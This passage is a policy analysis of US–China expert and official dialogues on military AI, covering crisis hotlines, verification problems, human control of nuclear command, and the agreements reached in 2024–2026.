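The message can only help if China has not already retaliated. Dong Ting, writing about hotlines in the same volume, noted that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. In her view, the hotline the two governments set up in 1963 gave leaders a few hours to think. An automated cyber exchange might leave them only minutes.

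Jiang's hotline therefore needs something like Sisson's rule. The American explanation may arrive in time if a Chinese officer has to approve the counterattack, but probably not if a Chinese AI system can strike back on its own. However, waiting for approval also gives a real attacker more time, so armed forces will have good reasons to resist the rule.

### Could either side check?

Kahl raised the most serious objection to his own list. Software that could be useful for an attack is likely to run on both civilian and military networks, and even within the armed forces it is extremely difficult to tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. He called this a "double-distinguishability problem". Closer inspection might solve it, but it could also expose weaknesses and help spies, so governments may prefer no agreement.

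Sisson's rule would be at least as hard to check. A victim might detect an intrusion and even find signs of AI in it, but could not tell whether a human had ordered it. Commitments to keep nuclear weapons under human control raise the same difficulty. In an interview described in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asked how meaningful such commitments are when "it's really hard to verify any use of AI in nuclear command and control".

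Kahl suggested looking for "no-regrets" measures, worth taking even without strict verification. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) similarly argued that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military innovation. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argued that it is more useful to judge the governments' own plans for AI talks as confidence-building measures than as arms control, because the plans include no enforcement or verification. Jiang conceded that his recommendations "fall far short" of verifiable assurances but argued that doing nothing would make matters worse.

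These answers work well for notices of exercises. If China announces a drone exercise and then holds it, the United States gains information without giving anything up. The answers are less convincing for a pledge to leave NC3 alone. A cautious government would keep defending its systems as if the pledge did not exist, so it would gain little security from it. The pledge could still increase the political damage to the attacker if the victim discovered an attack, and give officials on the attacker's side a reason to refuse to plan one.

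A ban on all AI in nuclear command would at least be simple to state. According to the South China Morning Post, Geiss, the head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said that countries broadly agreed to keep AI strictly out of nuclear command and control. He also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define.

Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic and wants governments to also consider the possible benefits. Jiang's brief lists some, including faster reactions, a better picture of events and more resilient systems. Baptista and Chen cited Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who said both countries already show signs of adding AI to nuclear and related systems.

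Sun would instead divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, find the risks at each and look for red lines that both sides could accept. This approach fits the way armed forces use AI better than a total ban does, but he has not said where most of the lines should be. The hardest cases, such as sorting warning data, are early in the process.

Jiang's brief also suggests a ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned platforms. The United States and China would first keep nuclear-armed unmanned platforms out of disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other states and eventually discuss a treaty. Outsiders can observe an unmanned vessel more easily than code, but they may not be able to tell what it carries. Sun noted in his reply to Sisson that many missiles and bombers can deliver both nuclear and conventional weapons, and that it is often technically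 infeasible to tell the two apart.

### Would Beijing answer the hotline?

In *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University and Alison McFarland of Princeton found that China rarely used earlier crisis lines during crises. After American forces accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China's leader, Jiang Zemin, refused President Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, after a collision between military aircraft, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

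The title of their article refers to a Chinese suspicion that hotlines make the United States more willing to take risks near China, like seatbelts for drivers who speed. Chinese strategists also see crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. Junior officers have little authority to speak to foreigners, so nobody wants to respond until top leaders have decided what to do, which can take days.

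The defence line had one clear success in autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland suggested that China welcomed the call because it feared that American military action might be imminent. China could be just as eager for an explanation if its nuclear warning system appeared to be under attack.

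That would help if American software was at fault. If a Chinese system caused the incident, Beijing would have to explain what happened, and the hierarchy that delays its answers would also delay the explanation.

A text-based line might reduce the problem. Freeman and McFarland took up the risk researcher Christian Ruhl's proposal for a system that would let officials acknowledge a message without formally replying. Qi's template would suit such a line because a duty officer would only need to fill in agreed fields, although the leadership would have to authorise this in advance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* likewise favoured simpler agreements for specific situations. It noted that China had avoided using its line with the Philippines but had agreed to set one up with the Vietnamese navy.

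Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, were more optimistic about regular talks. They argued that the two countries can sustain them if the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Their model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the two governments. Regular meetings could settle the format of messages and who may send them, but they do not guarantee that anyone will answer. Freeman and McFarland found that China generally suspends routine military contacts during a crisis. They gave unofficial channels part of the credit for the success in 2020, because Track II participants had passed Chinese concerns on to American defence officials.

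## Has the dialogue changed official US–China talks on AI?

In 2020, Track II participants helped by passing on one specific worry. It is harder to show that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has changed what the two governments agree on. Its participants have several times proposed steps that the governments later took. The main example is human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which President Biden and President Xi endorsed in November 2024. But the governments had other reasons to act, and the people who credit the dialogue mostly run it, take part in it or fund it.

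### The first official talks

On 15 November 2023, when the dialogue was four years old, Biden and Xi endorsed the idea of official talks on AI. Hass and Kahl wrote for Brookings in April 2024 that the dialogue's teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing directly with each other. They did not claim that the teams had brought about the agreement.

Hass and Kahl also suggested an agenda for the official talks, which were due to begin within weeks. Officials could discuss how human oversight and international law might prevent unintended military escalation. They could also discuss dangers to both countries, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids or AI that helps somebody release a dangerous pathogen. Hass and Kahl devoted a long passage to deepfakes. They asked whether the governments should require labels on AI-generated content,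 and which channel officials should use when a fake video from one country starts to circulate in the other.

The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. On the Brookings podcast two years later, Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and results. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blamed the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

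The Geneva meeting is evidence against any strong claim that the dialogue influenced official talks. Both governments could follow the dialogue through observers and summary reports, and Hass and Kahl had published their agenda a few weeks before the meeting. If the dialogue had prepared the governments well, their delegations should at least have agreed on what they had come to discuss. But the dialogue's experts had no say in who went to Geneva and could not have kept trade disputes out of the meeting.

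### What the nuclear statement covers

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. The statement is not legally binding.

The Lima statement covers only the "decision" to use nuclear weapons. In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani pointed out that armed forces could also use AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), to analyse warning data, support planning or predict which components will fail. The statement does not restrict any of these uses.

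Suppose an AI system mistakes a routine rocket launch for a missile attack. A second system recommends retaliation, and a president with only minutes to decide agrees. The government has still kept its promise to leave that decision to humans. Mennesson and Harjani gave two reasons to take such a case seriously. Secrecy limits the data that engineers can use to train systems for nuclear command, so those systems may misinterpret an unusual event. People under pressure also tend to defer to a machine that seems more precise and neutral than they are.

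The United States had already made a broader commitment. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that promise to earlier steps in the process:

| NC3 function | Possible use of AI | Does the Lima statement require a human? | Does the 2022 US pledge? |
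|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Analysing data from warning sensors | No | Yes, where critical to the decision |
| Planning | Comparing possible responses | No | Yes, where critical to the decision |
| Decision-making | Choosing whether to launch | Yes | Yes |
| Force direction | Passing on and carrying out the order | Not clearly | Yes |
| Force management | Predicting which parts will fail | No | Probably not |

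Even the American pledge would allow AI in all five functions, as long as a person takes part in the steps that matter. It is also unclear whether the pledge still holds. Mennesson and Harjani reported in October 2025 that President Trump had decided to skip the posture review, which every administration since 1994 had produced. They found no mention of AI in nuclear command in either country's latest AI plan, and thought it unrealistic to expect the two governments to limit that use of AI.

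### Where did the nuclear principle come from?

Participants in the dialogue had published the principle seven months before Lima. In their April 2024 article, Hass and Kahl reported a common understanding between the teams that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl said the participants were "proud to say" that Biden and Xi had endorsed this principle. Forrest, the dialogue's funder, went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

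Kahl's remark shows only the order of events. Forrest makes a causal claim, but it is hard to accept because the teams had agreed on the principle before either published a glossary, and two governments are unlikely to need 26 definitions to agree that a human should decide whether to start a nuclear war.

The order of events also makes it harder to credit the dialogue, because the American pledge of 2022 came before the participants' article. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year, at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy at the time, so the American participants may have brought their government's position into the dialogue, rather than the dialogue shaping that position. Similarly, Schonander and MacCarthy argued that each government already thought the restraint was a good idea for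 its own reasons, and that diplomats negotiated only the timing and context of the Lima announcement.

In Lima, China publicly made the commitment too, as Washington had openly been asking it to do. According to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, the State Department official Paul Dean said on 2 May 2024 that the United States would welcome such a statement from China and Russia. Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, thought China already shared the American view. Chan cited a speech that March in which China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said countries should keep relevant weapon systems under human control at all times. But Chan thought Beijing might hesitate to make an explicit pledge while Washington refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first.

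At most, then, the dialogue could have made China more willing to say publicly what it probably already believed. American officials could have learned from the dialogue that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle, which would have made it seem worth asking for. Chinese officials could have read in the organisers' reports that the Americans were offering the same restraint they were asking of China.

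An official in Beijing could have heard similar ideas from groups other than the Brookings–Tsinghua teams. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) mentions the International Dialogues on AI Safety and a growing number of Track II dialogues that discuss AI risks.

The best evidence would be testimony from the officials who negotiated the statement, particularly if they remembered using something from the dialogue. Kahl had left government by then. The dialogue plausibly made China's agreement a little easier to get, but Washington would probably have sought it anyway.

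### Why the official talks resumed

After Geneva, more than two years passed without another official dialogue on AI. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams held five numbered rounds in that time. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors.

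MacCarthy and Schonander traced the change to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations so that they could protect their systems, but none was Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. This explains the timing better than the dialogue does, since the dialogue's participants had been meeting all along. It also helps explain why officials now talked mainly about hackers and terrorists instead of weapons.

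Experts disagreed about how much the official talks should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted specialists from both governments to exchange methods for testing AI models and reducing their risks, without bargaining over limits. They cited two more ambitious ideas. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thought that the governments could set up a way to manage crises and define red lines, including for autonomous military escalation.

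Participants in the dialogue concentrated on preparation for official talks. Hass said the governments must agree on an agenda before meeting, to avoid repeating the Geneva talks. On 3 September 2026, Xiao criticised Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while expanding its sanctions and export controls. He also criticised Beijing for calling for substantive technical talks without publishing a clear agenda, which left the United States to propose many of the topics.

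### The September agreement

The official talks restarted as part of a trade negotiation. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism during a recent round of economic talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese text used the term "AI" and said the exchange would take place in November.

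The passages on the channel are one sentence each and do not define an incident or mention the armed forces. The two teams defined loss of control differently, so the governments could easily disagree about what to report. A channel between civilian agencies might also be of little use if one country's software disabled part of the other's nuclear warning system.

At a Brookings event in October, experts outside government still had modest expectations. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said "the short answer is no" when asked whether arms control was a suitable framework. He said the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack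 the data such negotiations would need.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had given a speech nine days earlier in preparation for the meeting. According to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control.

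The accounts of the meeting differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) that Trump spoke of a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

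Bessent claimed much more the next day. The Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quoted him as saying the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

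The two versions set different rules. In the earlier example, an officer sends a drone to search for tanks, and it attacks one without asking. The first version would require some human involvement in the attack, because the attack is a military decision. The second would probably be satisfied once the officer had launched the mission. Neither version specifies whether the person involved must approve an attack or may simply watch, and the two teams answered that question differently in their glossaries.

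Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks ("US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", November 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of a common position than the Lima statement, whose wording both governments published. If Beijing confirms it, the agreement would extend the idea of human control well beyond nuclear weapons, as Sun Chenghao had proposed in June. Trump and Xi have another chance to put something in writing in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

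### Proposals and results

The official results come closest to the participants' ideas on communication and on misuse by non-state actors. They contain little about weapons.

| What participants proposed | What the governments had announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (both teams, reported April 2024) | Endorsed by Biden and Xi in November 2024 |
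| Talks on human oversight of military AI (Hass and Kahl, April 2024) | A meeting in Geneva in 2024, and an unwritten agreement claimed by Bessent in 2026 |
| Talks on AI threats to infrastructure and public safety (Hass and Kahl, April 2024) | A dialogue on AI risks, with US interest in keeping models from non-state actors |
| Channels and labels for dealing with deepfakes (Hass and Kahl, April 2024) | No specific measure |
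| Notice of exercises with autonomous systems (Kahl, November 2025) | No specific measure |
| Emergency contact points for AI incidents (Xiao, September 2026) | A communication channel, with its scope undefined |
| Human authority over cyberattacks on nuclear command (Sisson, September 2026) | No specific measure |

The incident channel looks like the clearest success after Lima, but the dialogue may have had little influence on it. The governments agreed to set up the channel three weeks after Xiao called for designated contact points between government agencies. That is very little time for an article to change a negotiation between two large bureaucracies, and officials had probably begun discussing the channel before she published. Triolo and others outside the dialogue were also recommending some form of crisis communication. Kahl's earlier proposals, from November 2025, had more time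 to influence the talks, but they concerned military systems in particular.

When Reuters reported on Sisson and Jiang's proposals in September, neither government had publicly endorsed them. The official statements that followed made general promises about human control but did not endorse the specific limits on cyberattacks and nuclear command that Sisson and Jiang propose in their paper.

### Is Track II worth the effort?

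Hass said on the Brookings podcast that he had heard scepticism about Track II both inside government and since leaving it. The obvious complaint is that the participants cannot put their proposals into effect, so they may spend years refining a rule that no official has agreed to consider. Chan said at the October event that it "matters a lot to have the official dialogue", because Chinese participants need approval from the top, though he was not attacking Track II.

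Sceptics can also cite Xiao, who wrote that experts already discuss many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles are political. If she is right, another round of expert talks may produce better proposals without making either government more willing to adopt them.

In reply to the sceptics, Edelman agreed that Track II's members are not the government and said that it can never claim more access than official talks. He described its purpose as giving officials better ideas than they would otherwise have. He compared it to a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity that he had taken part in, whose findings governments could also ignore.

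The comparison with UN expert groups is a little generous, because governments nominate the experts in those groups and so have more of a stake in the result than in a private dialogue. The deniability that Edelman values also makes his argument hard to test. A government that borrows an idea has no reason to say where it came from, and outsiders cannot easily contradict a participant who claims credit. Official silence therefore does not suggest that the dialogue had influence, though it is only weak evidence that it had none.

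Xiao offered a better defence at the January 2025 webinar, when she said that governments might not yet be ready to discuss military AI directly and that academics and think tanks should do the research beforehand. The long gap in official talks after Geneva supports her argument. When the governments returned to the subject in 2026, each had experts who had spent years working through definitions and crisis scenarios with the other side. Their experience would have been useful even if officials adopted none of their wording.

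The value of this preparation depends on whether officials use it. In her September article, Xiao described an "expertise-authority gap," in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to make policy and manage crises. The mismatched delegations in Geneva were one example. A Track II dialogue can bring the two groups together, but Xiao warned that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wanted them to be able to take part without worrying that it would make later travel or academic exchanges harder.
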